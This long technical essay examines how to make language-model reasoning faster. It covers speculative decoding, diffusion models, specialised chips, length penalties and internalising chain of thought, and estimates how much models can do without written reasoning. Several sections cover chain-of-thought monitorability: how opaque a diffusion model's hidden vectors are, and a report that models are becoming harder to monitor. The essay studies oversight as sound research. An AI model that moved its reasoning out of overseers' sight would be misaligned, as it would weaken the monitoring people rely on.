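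The premium for moderate speed has fallen. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, the same speed-up cost up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Speed* listed a speed-up of 1.5 times in the company's coding agent for 2 to 2.5 times the credits, for models that OpenAI has since replaced. Cheaper hardware, competition or weak demand at the old prices could each explain the fall, so prices alone don't show how much customers want speed.

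Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish sales figures for its faster service, and the indirect evidence of demand is mixed. OpenAI limits access to Ultrafast because capacity is short, which could mean strong demand or few chips. According to PyTorchKR's *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), individual subscribers can get Ultrafast only on a $500-a-month plan. That plan also has the largest usage allowance, so not everyone who buys it is paying for speed. Anthropic's fast mode is off by default for business teams, and subscribers are charged separately for it, which probably limits the number of users.

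A customer can also shorten the wait by choosing a lower reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's average time per task falls from 22.2 minutes at its highest setting to 3.6 minutes at its lowest, and its cost falls from $6.24 to $1.42. If a task doesn't need the extra reasoning, the lower setting offers a bigger speed-up than Fast mode, and customers have a financial reason to try it before they pay for faster decoding.

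### How many tokens fit

The table below shows how many tokens a model can write one after another within each delay. The real numbers are smaller because the network, prefill, tools and speech processing also take time. At 1,000 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra's longest typical reasoning, at 10,000 tokens, would just fit within the 10-second limit on attention. At the same speed, a model could write only 200 tokens in the gap between human speakers and one token in a motor controller's cycle.

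| Use | Accepted delay | Tokens at 100 per second | Tokens at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a robot's joints in position | 1 ms | 0 | 1 |
| Turning camera images into robot movements | 20–100 ms | 2–10 | 20–100 |
| Updating a self-driving car's path | 100 ms | 10 | 100 |
| Screen response that feels instant | 0.1 s | 10 | 100 |
| Spoken reply at human speed | 0.2 s | 20 | 200 |
| Screen response that preserves a train of thought | 1 s | 100 | 1,000 |
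| Spoken reply before the delay becomes hard to bear | 4 s | 400 | 4,000 |
| Screen response before attention drifts | 10 s | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chatbot reply, longest delay in the experiment | 20 s | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Coding agent with a person waiting | about 15 s to 1 minute | 1,500–6,000 | 15,000–60,000 |
| Background job at a discount | 2–8 hours | 720,000–2.9 million | 7.2–29 million |

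## How much faster can models write out their reasoning?

Methods already in use or built as prototypes let a model write its reasoning roughly 1.5 to 14 times as fast while keeping all or nearly all of it in text. Some produce several tokens per forward pass, some make each pass faster, and others run several lines of reasoning in parallel. Most give their largest speedups when few users share the chips, and the fastest either cost several times the normal price or lose some accuracy.

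### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that are nearly idle when a chip generates text for a single user. A small, fast model, called the drafter, proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. Checking is quick because, as in prefill, the tokens already exist and the model can process them in parallel.

With a draft of *k* tokens, one round goes as follows:

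1. The drafter writes *k* tokens one after another and records the probability it gave to each.
2. The main model processes all *k* in one forward pass, which yields its own probabilities at each position and at the position after the last.
3. The software goes through the draft from the start, accepting or rejecting each token. At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft.
4. It draws a replacement for the rejected token or, if it accepted the whole draft, one extra token from the main model's probabilities.

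Every round therefore adds at least one token. Suppose a model has just written "17 × 20 = 340" and is about to continue "and 17 × 4 = 68". A drafter could easily get "and 17 × 4 =" right but the number wrong. The main model would then accept the five correct tokens and supply the sixth itself, in one pass.

The exact version of the method does not change the main model's output probabilities. If the drafter gives a token *x* probability *q(x)* and the main model gives it *p(x)*, the software accepts a drafted *x* with probability min(1, *p(x)*/*q(x)*). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, *p(x)* − *q(x)*), which favours tokens that the drafter proposes less often than the main model would.

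A token *x* can reach the output in two ways. The drafter proposes it and the software accepts it, which has probability

*q(x)* × min(1, *p(x)*/*q(x)*) = min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*).

Or the software rejects the draft and draws *x* as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(*p*, *q*), which equals Σ max(0, *p* − *q*) because the main model's probabilities sum to 1. This cancels the constant that makes the replacement probabilities sum to 1, so the second route contributes exactly max(0, *p(x)* − *q(x)*). Adding the two gives

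min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*) + max(0, *p(x)* − *q(x)*) = *p(x)*.

For example, suppose the main model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The software accepts a drafted "yes" with probability 0.5/0.8, so "yes" comes out 50% of the time. It always accepts a drafted "no", which happens 20% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects a drafted "yes" and replaces it with "no", which brings the total for "no" to 50%.

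A poor drafter therefore wastes time but doesn't affect quality, and anyone monitoring the reasoning sees the same kind of text as before. Looser versions, which accept any draft token the main model finds plausible, are faster but lose this guarantee.

The gain depends on how often the main model accepts a draft token. If it accepts each with probability *a*, independently of the others, a round always yields a first token, yields a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number of tokens per check is

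1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is about 3.4. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises it only to 4.3, and no draft length can raise it above 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) = 5. Drafting also takes time. If writing each draft token takes 5% as long as a pass of the main model, a four-token draft adds 20% to the time per round, and the speed-up falls from 3.4 to 2.8.

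### Where the drafts come from

The drafter can be a separate small model, but it has to predict the main model's output well. Multi-token prediction instead builds the drafter into the main model. During pre-training, developers add a small module that learns to predict the next token from the main model's last hidden state and the token just chosen. The module can be small because the hidden state already holds much of what the main model has computed about the text. The main model still checks the module's drafts.

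*deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes an optional module for speculative decoding that increases DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters. A third kind of drafter needs no model. It searches for an earlier passage that matches the last few tokens and proposes the tokens that followed it. This works well when a coding agent reproduces a file with small changes.

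*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) states that the best methods produce 3 to 6 tokens per pass from drafts of eight. By the formula above, that implies an acceptance rate of about 0.68 to 0.9. The team's own measurement shows a smaller benefit. Multi-token prediction made Google's Gemma 4 model, which uses about 4 billion of its 25 billion parameters for each token, about 1.5 times as fast, raising its speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second for one user on an H100.

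A better drafter could speed up decoding further. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose running the drafter on a specialised chip beside the GPU. In their simulations, this makes large open models up to 6.6 times faster at the highest reasoning setting, but they have not yet manufactured the chip.

### Why the gain shrinks when many users share a chip

Speculative decoding depends on idle arithmetic, and operators already use much of that arithmetic by serving many users together. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, express the time saved in one step as roughly

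**draft tokens × [(1 − share rejected) × time saved per accepted token − time to check one token].**

Checking tokens takes almost no extra time when the chip is serving few users. When it is serving many, its arithmetic units are fully occupied, and checking a token takes as long as writing one. The method then makes generation slower, because accepted tokens save no time and rejected tokens are wasted work.

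In tests on a coding agent running Qwen3-8B, the trained drafter EAGLE-3 made the model more than 2.5 times as fast when it handled one request at a time, but slower than ordinary decoding when more than 32 requests could share a batch. The main model rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's draft tokens and 89% of those from a simple copying method. Multi-token prediction slowed a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.73 times its normal speed in batches of up to 256.

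The researchers' own method, AgentSpec, copies drafts from the agent's earlier text but restricts where it looks. They found that repeated passages nearly always occur within the same kind of step for the same user query. For example, reasoning repeats earlier reasoning, and tool calls repeat earlier tool calls. AgentSpec therefore keeps a separate store for each kind of step, and it gives longer drafts to requests where the earlier passages continue the same way. This cut the share of rejected tokens to 26%. In batches of up to 256, three models running four agent workloads produced 1.07 to 2.02 times as many tokens per second as with ordinary decoding.

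For the coding agent, the 90th-percentile time from request to final answer (the time that only the slowest tenth of requests exceed) fell by a factor of up to 1.47. The models were all small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the figures for a frontier model could differ. Still, they suggest that the realistic gain on a busy server is much smaller than the gain for one user on a dedicated chip. An operator can get the larger gain by keeping batches small, which is one reason a fast service costs more.

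### Starting the tool before the reasoning ends

Speculation can also apply to a whole tool call. SPORK, the system that Bai and colleagues built, runs the tool while the model is still reasoning about it:

1. The model begins its reasoning as usual.
2. After the first token, the software starts a second stream from the same cache and forces it to write a tool call immediately.
3. If the model gives that call a high enough probability, the software runs the tool. If not, it can try again later in the reasoning.
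4. When the main stream reaches its own tool call, the software compares the two. If the tool and its arguments match exactly, the result is already available or on its way. Otherwise the software runs the correct call.

On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Qwen3-32B named the right tool 98% of the time after a single token of reasoning. It got the exact arguments right only 7.6% of the time at that point, 61% after four fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. So the reasoning contributed little to the choice of tool and much more to the arguments, although some of the early mismatches were probably differences in wording. Waiting longer makes the guess better but leaves less time to run the tool while the model is still reasoning.

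SPORK cut the median time per GAIA question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th percentile from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original. It can't save more than the time spent on tools, which was 19% of the total. Wrong guesses do no harm when the tool only looks something up, but they could when the tool takes an action such as sending a payment.

SPORK also depends on slow reasoning. Bai and colleagues found no benefit when the model called tools without reasoning first, because the tool calls had no reasoning to overlap with. An agent that reasoned faster, in text or in hidden states, would gain less from SPORK for the same reason.

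### Several lines of reasoning at once

A model can also split its reasoning into branches. To debug a crash, it could examine the database, the network code and the latest changes at the same time in three separate streams of ordinary text, then read all three and continue from there. Each read of the model's weights serves all three streams, just as it can serve requests from several users.

In B300 measurements by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, a small model took 2.15 milliseconds to write a token in one stream and 4.09 milliseconds to write one in each of eight parallel streams. Suppose a task needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and 8,000 of these divide evenly into eight branches. Writing everything in sequence takes 21.5 seconds. If the model writes the branches in parallel, they take 4.1 seconds and the 2,000 sequential tokens take 4.3, for a total of 8.4 seconds, which is 2.6 times as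 fast. Adding more branches would help less and less, because the sequential tokens would still take 4.3 seconds.

The example optimistically assumes that four fifths of the work can be divided and that all the branches finish together. In practice, the model has to wait for the slowest branch. It also has to divide the work before it has worked through much of the problem, and branches without access to one another's text may repeat the same steps.

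Parallel branches can't shorten a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model may have to prove one lemma before it can state the next, and an agent can't interpret a test result before it has run the test. According to Bai and colleagues, only 15–25% of tool calls on GAIA and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, could run alongside the preceding call. Even at 25%, running those calls in parallel would reduce the number of successive calls by at most a quarter, making that part of the run up to 1.33 times as fast. The share of reasoning that can be divided may be higher, since a model often considers several ideas between calls.

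Branches can also make separate attempts at the whole problem, and the model or the software then picks the most common answer. This improves accuracy without a longer wait but does not make any single attempt faster. Several shorter attempts could replace some long reasoning, though they would generate more tokens in total.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

The other way to write faster is to make each pass shorter. Some companies build chips with enough fast memory on board to hold the weights next to the arithmetic units, so the chips don't have to read them from external memory. Cerebras, whose chips run OpenAI's Ultrafast service, is the best-known example. At Ultrafast's top speed of 750 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 13 seconds.

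That speed is OpenAI's own figure. Independent figures for large models are much lower, and they mostly describe standard services. Artificial Analysis measured 39 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra and 103 for Claude Fable 5.2. The DeepLearning.AI article lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 78. GPU services can be faster with good software. According to the vLLM project, the cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM's open-source software to reach 230 tokens per second per user with DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers report for the same model.

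Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip that holds a small model of 1.7 billion parameters and the caches of twelve users. The model's structure is built into the circuits, so there is no delay from launching programs. They estimate that the chip would take 50 microseconds per token for each user, 110 times as fast as a B300 serving twelve users. An average turn of agent reasoning would take 57 milliseconds instead of 2.46 seconds. These estimates come from circuit simulations, and the researchers concede that carefully tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve the advantage.

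The main drawback is limited memory capacity. On a chip of that size, an unmodified Qwen3-1.7B leaves room for only one conversation of 16,000 tokens. A trillion-parameter model has nearly 600 times as many weights, so it would need hundreds of such chips, and the time spent passing results between them would become important again. Larger on-board memories reduce the number of chips needed, but fast memory still takes up far more chip area per gigabyte than external memory does. This is probably part of why Ultrafast is expensive and in short supply.

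### Text diffusion

All the methods so far speed up a model that commits to its text from left to right. A text diffusion model writes a whole block at once and then revises it. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining Gemma 4, works on blocks of 256 tokens:

1. The software fills the block with random tokens.
2. In one forward pass, the model estimates the probabilities of the correct token at all 256 positions. Each position can draw on those after it as well as those before it.
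3. The software keeps the tokens the model is most confident about and replaces the others with new random ones.
4. The model repeats the pass with the updated block, and it can still change tokens that it kept earlier.
5. When the model is confident of the whole block and its best guess has stopped changing, the software adds the block to the cache and starts the next one.

A 256-token block takes about 12 passes on average and at most 48. The average works out to about 20 tokens per pass, far more than speculative decoding achieves. Each pass takes about three times as long as an ordinary one, largely because the 256 tokens together need 84 groups of weights per layer, while a single token needs 8. Even so, the model generates about 1,480 tokens per second on one H100, nearly five times the speed of Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction.

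Filling 256 positions in one pass makes the model less accurate because it chooses each token independently of the others. If a sentence could end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", the first pass may produce "New Angeles", which a later pass has to correct. The DiffusionGemma Team tested the new model in its normal mode, then ran the same weights one token at a time, and compared both with the original model.

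| | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Customer service agent (Tau2 Retail) | 71.5% | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |
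| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

(Gemma 4's speed is with multi-token prediction.)

The loss is negligible on easy problems and largest on competition mathematics, where most of it disappears when the same weights write in sequence. This fits the idea that hard problems need many dependent steps, which a dozen passes over a block can't always provide. DiffusionGemma takes more passes on harder material, about 9 per block on school mathematics and 17 on competitive programming. But it also writes shorter answers, so parallel writing may not explain the whole loss.

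From these averages, DiffusionGemma needs 2.7 seconds for an answer and Gemma 4 needs 24. Much of that advantage disappears if Gemma 4 runs with its reasoning mode turned off. It then writes 1,816 tokens in about 6 seconds and scores 80.0% on AIME, 73.7% on GPQA and 72.6% on LiveCodeBench, each at least slightly better than DiffusionGemma with reasoning. Diffusion is therefore about twice as fast as the ordinary model at comparable or lower accuracy. As with speculative decoding, the advantage also shrinks when many users share the hardware. At about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction begins to produce more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma, though the team had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches.

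The main commercial diffusion models are Inception's Mercury series. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* lists the September 2026 model at 770 tokens per second, against a median of 109 for comparable models. It scores 12 on the Intelligence Index, just below the median of 13 for models in its price range. The independent speed figure is about 30% lower than the 1,107 tokens per second given in Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Speeds also vary over time. The previous model, Mercury 2, ran at 939 tokens per second in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, and at 455 in late September, according to its *Inception* page.

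Even at these speeds, reasoning causes a noticeable wait. Mercury 2.5 took 3.6 seconds to reach the first token of its answer. In October, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3, which the company says is over 40 times larger than the first Mercury and runs at 1,068 tokens per second. Inception compares Mercury 3's quality with that of two small, fast models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Nobody appears to have shown that diffusion works at the level of the best models.

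### What passes between the revisions

Diffusion models differ in what they carry from one pass to the next, and this determines whether their reasoning stays in text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two types. In one, which includes the open models LLaDA and Dream, each pass takes in and outputs only a block of tokens, some of which may be blank. The drafts may look garbled, but an overseer can read everything carried from one pass to the next.

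DiffusionGemma hands over the tokens plus one vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how the model computes it. The model has a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, called an embedding, and it averages these using the probabilities from the latest pass:

**vector at a position = sum over all tokens of (probability of the token × its embedding).**

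A small network then transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token currently at that position. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 40%, the block contains one of them, or a random token, while the vector carries a mixture of both. This lets the model carry several possibilities from one pass to the next without writing them out as tokens.

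This makes DiffusionGemma a borderline case between written and hidden reasoning. The chain of vectors is short because it restarts with each block and only finished text carries over, but it can still span up to 48 passes within a block. Engels and colleagues calculate that the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text, is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if people can't read the vectors and 1.1 times if they can. They argue that people can mostly read them, while Redwood Research counts the vectors as hidden.

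### How much is left for hidden reasoning to save?

Hidden reasoning would have to compete with these faster ways of writing, so comparing it with today's standard speeds overstates its advantage. The table takes an agent whose reasoning makes up 86% of the tokens it writes, as in the earlier examples, and compares removing all the reasoning with writing every token 14 times as fast, the largest speedup OpenAI advertises.

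| Decoding's share of the run | Reasoning removed, standard speed | All text kept, 14 times as fast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6.4× | 11× | 34× |
| 60% | 2.1× | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| 30% | 1.35× | 1.39× | 1.42× |

In every row, writing text faster speeds up the agent more than removing its reasoning does. In the middle row, an agent that already writes 14 times as fast gains only about 9% more by dropping its reasoning, because it spends most of its time waiting for tools and other overheads. It would gain even less by moving its reasoning out of text. Only an agent that spends almost all its time decoding would still become much faster.

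These figures don't include cost. Faster text weakens the case for hidden reasoning based on waiting time more than the case based on cost. A customer who pays three to six times as much per token for Ultrafast has a reason to want fewer tokens, and an operator with full servers gains little from speculative decoding or diffusion. If hidden reasoning turned out to need less computation than written reasoning for the same accuracy, it would be attractive even if it were no faster.

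DiffusionGemma also helps little with the strictest deadlines. It takes about 0.16 seconds to finish a typical block, which is nearly as long as the gap between speakers in a conversation. A robot that has to turn camera images into movement every 20 milliseconds would have time for only one of the model's passes.

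## Can a model reason in fewer forward passes?

A model can often reach the same answer in fewer forward passes. Developers can train it to write less, use a more capable model that needs fewer steps, or train a model to do the reasoning in its layers instead of writing it down. Without writing any reasoning, leading models can already answer some questions that take people several minutes. But a model has a fixed number of layers, so each pass can only do a fixed number of dependent steps, and long chains of reasoning still need many passes.

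The time saved depends on how many tokens the model writes and how long each one takes:

**new time ÷ old time = (new tokens ÷ old tokens) × (new time per token ÷ old time per token)**

A model that takes twice as long per token but needs a third as many tokens answers in two thirds of the time. An agent saves less, because shorter reasoning doesn't shorten its tool calls or its answers. If reasoning makes up 86% of the tokens, as in the earlier examples, cutting it to a third leaves 43% of the total. At twice the time per token, decoding then takes 85% as long as before. If decoding took up 60% of the original run time, the whole run takes 91% as long.

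### Training a model to write less

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, extra tokens cost the model nothing. A length penalty puts a price on them. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest form:

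- reward = 1 − γ × (tokens written), if the answer is right
- reward = 0, if it is wrong

The penalty per token, γ, has to be small. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 60% of the time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time with 20,000. With γ = 0.00001, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for the short attempts and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the long ones, so training favours longer reasoning. With γ = 0.00002, the averages are 0.54 and 0.48, so training favours shorter reasoning even though it is less accurate. On an easy problem that the model always solves, shorter reasoning gets a higher reward at either value of γ.

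A single length penalty can therefore suit easy problems and be too strong for hard ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* gives this mismatch as one reason simple penalties often make models less accurate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested different strengths of a related penalty. At a strength of 1.0, answers became much shorter but accuracy barely improved on the original model's. As the strength fell, answers grew longer and accuracy rose, then levelled off. The researchers chose 0.33, near the point where lowering the strength further stopped improving accuracy.

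Shorter reasoning isn't always less accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several length penalties on three models and two kinds of task, and found that the accuracy of a single attempt rises with length up to a point and then falls. But the most common answer across many attempts keeps getting more accurate. Longer reasoning makes the right answer more likely to be the most common one, but it also makes individual attempts vary more around that answer.

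A made-up case with two questions shows how both can happen. At medium length, the model gets question A right 90% of the time and question B 30% of the time, and it gives one wrong answer to B more often than the right one. A single attempt is right 60% of the time on average, and the most common answer is right only for A. With longer reasoning, the model gets A right 60% of the time and B 45%, and its mistakes are spread over many different answers. A single attempt is right only 52.5% of the time on average, but the most common answer is right for both questions.

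For someone waiting on one attempt, moderately shortening the reasoning can save time and improve accuracy. A service that runs many attempts in parallel and takes a vote has more reason to let each one run long. Developers have to find the best length by trial, since the right length penalty differs between models and methods.

Newer methods adjust the length penalty to each problem. *APR* (2026) describes several, including ShorterBetter, which uses the length of the shortest correct attempt as its target, and others that estimate difficulty from how often the model succeeds. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts a model's attempts at each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. Training then rewards length on that question if the longer half is more accurate, penalises it if the shorter half is, and ignores it if they are equal. The comparison uses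 attempts that training already requires, and its result changes as the model improves.

*APR* objects that such methods still treat an answer's length as a single number. They can't distinguish a repeated check from a step the answer depends on, so pressure to be brief may remove either.

### Using a more capable model

A better model makes fewer false starts. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A model might try 5 and 5, find that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. A model that tried 3 and 7 first would write about half as much, without any training to be brief.

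In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, the smaller model, Luna, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, according to Raschka. Luna therefore has to generate tokens more than 1.8 times as fast as Sol to finish first. If it generates them twice as fast, it still takes 90% of Sol's time.

Epoch AI's rough rule is that speed falls with the square root of model size. By that rule, a model four times as large is half as fast, so it has to use half as many tokens to finish in the same time. Better training can cut the number of tokens without making the model larger, so slower decoding doesn't offset any of the time saved.

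A more capable model needs less reasoning to reach a given level of accuracy, but total reasoning may not fall. Raschka finds that GPT-6 Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy, but not necessarily fewer across their reasoning settings. Customers can use this efficiency to tackle harder problems rather than to get answers sooner.

### Training written steps into the forward pass

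A model can also learn to do specific steps internally instead of writing them out. An early attempt, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one model to write its steps, then trained a second to predict the first model's hidden states from the question alone and use them to answer. With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers, but only 10% on products of two five-digit numbers.

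*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simpler method that worked better, stepwise internalisation, which removes the written steps one at a time. For example, long multiplication splits 12 × 34 into 48 + 360. The paper writes the digits of each number in reverse, because that order is easier for models, so the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer, 408, is "8 0 4".

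1. The model learns to write all six tokens of working and then the answer.
2. The researchers delete the first token, "8", from the training examples and continue training. The model now has to go straight to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer.
3. They delete the next token and train again, and so on.
4. After six deletions, the model writes the answer immediately after the question.

In symbols, if the full working has *m* tokens and the researchers have deleted the first *s*, training minimises

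−log P(answer, working tokens *s* + 1 to *m* | question).

Each deletion changes the task slightly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues reset part of the optimizer's state after each deletion, and about 2% of the time they deleted extra tokens early to give the model some practice at the next stage. Training went worse when they left out either measure, deleted twice as many tokens at a time, or started deleting from the end of the working.

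GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out its working. It was 11 times as fast as the version that wrote its steps. That version generated 14 times as many tokens (246 for the working and 19 for the answer, compared with 19 for the answer alone), which roughly accounts for the difference in speed. The same model trained only on questions and answers got none of these products right, which shows that the model needed the written steps to learn, even though it no longer needed them once trained.

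Internalisation worked less well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems in which the steps vary from one problem to the next.

| Model | Trained without steps | Steps internalised | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |

Mistral recovered less than half of the benefit of writing out the working, and Phi-3 recovered almost none. The working in these problems was also easy to internalise, because it was typically only 24 tokens long in the test set. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could internalise reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens and includes plans, guesses and corrections.

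Partial internalisation may be more practical. GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps of multiplying two eleven-digit numbers, but a version that had internalised some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing out every step. A developer could choose how many steps to remove based on how much accuracy the customer is willing to lose.

Later methods, such as Coconut and CODI, add passes that output a hidden state instead of a written step, so the reasoning doesn't all have to fit into the passes that write the answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reviews these methods and adds training signals for each hidden step, which makes training more stable.

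### How much models can do without writing

Frontier models have become much better at answering without written steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this with colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and the use of tools. The measure works as follows:

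1. Instructions and a fixed answer format stop the model from writing any reasoning before its answer.
2. The researchers estimate how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to this time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),**

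where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *s* sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691). An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for agents that do write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had earlier found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on mathematics alone, with the horizon doubling every nine months.

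A second measure translates more directly into waiting time. Ward and colleagues had o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a right answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Writing that many tokens at 100 per second would take 15 seconds.

The three-minute figure is rough, with a confidence interval from under a minute to about an hour. Another language model estimated the human times for some benchmarks, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. The figure could also be too low, because reasoning models get little training in answering immediately. A 50% success rate is also too low for someone who wants a fast, dependable answer.

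### Later figures

GPT-6 Astra did so well on these tests that they no longer measure it properly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the benchmarks, and Astra nearly or completely solved 10 of them. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics and 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 39% and 1%.

The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, but so few hard questions were left that the margin of error was too wide to be useful. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had solved gave 9 minutes. They judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that the upper limit depends on the assumed failures, and that Astra might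 well solve some two-to-four-hour tasks.

The horizon at 80% reliability depends much less on that assumption. It is 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them. This number matters more to anyone who wants to skip the reasoning to save time, and it is less than a tenth of the headline figure.

The horizon also varies by task, from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to more than two hours on spotting sabotage in another agent's actions. Mathematics is one of Astra's strengths. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra solved, without written working, problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

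Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028, so if the Astra estimate is even roughly right, progress has been much faster than they expected. Much of this progress probably comes from better pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, found that models reason better without writing if their pre-trained versions have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes to the models' architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Developers improve text prediction to make models better at everything, so models would probably come to need fewer written steps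 even if no customer wanted faster answers.

### Why a single pass is not enough

Redwood Research puts a figure on the limit that the number of layers sets. It estimates the longest chain of elementary operations in one pass of a standard model as roughly

**layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17),**

where the width is the number of values in each hidden state, and both logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms appear because a chip can add numbers in pairs, all at once: 8,192 numbers become 4,096 sums, then 2,048, and a single total after 13 rounds.

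For a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 serial operations. Doubling the width adds only 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. A wider model can store more information and do more in parallel, but it can't carry out a much longer chain of steps. Redwood Research finds that open models have hardly grown deeper in recent years, and that developers have added serial computation through written reasoning instead.

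A task with more dependent steps than one pass allows needs several passes, unless it has a shortcut, as many tasks do. For example, a model can add a thousand numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, which takes far fewer dependent steps than adding them one at a time. There is no obvious shortcut for scrambling a number by a complicated rule, then scrambling the result, and so on a thousand times. For many problems, nobody knows whether a shortcut exists.

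In practice, models run out of steps long before the formula's limit, since recalling a fact or doing a sum takes many elementary operations. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, tested this with questions that chain several facts together. One starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the chain longer by describing the city less and less directly.

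| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

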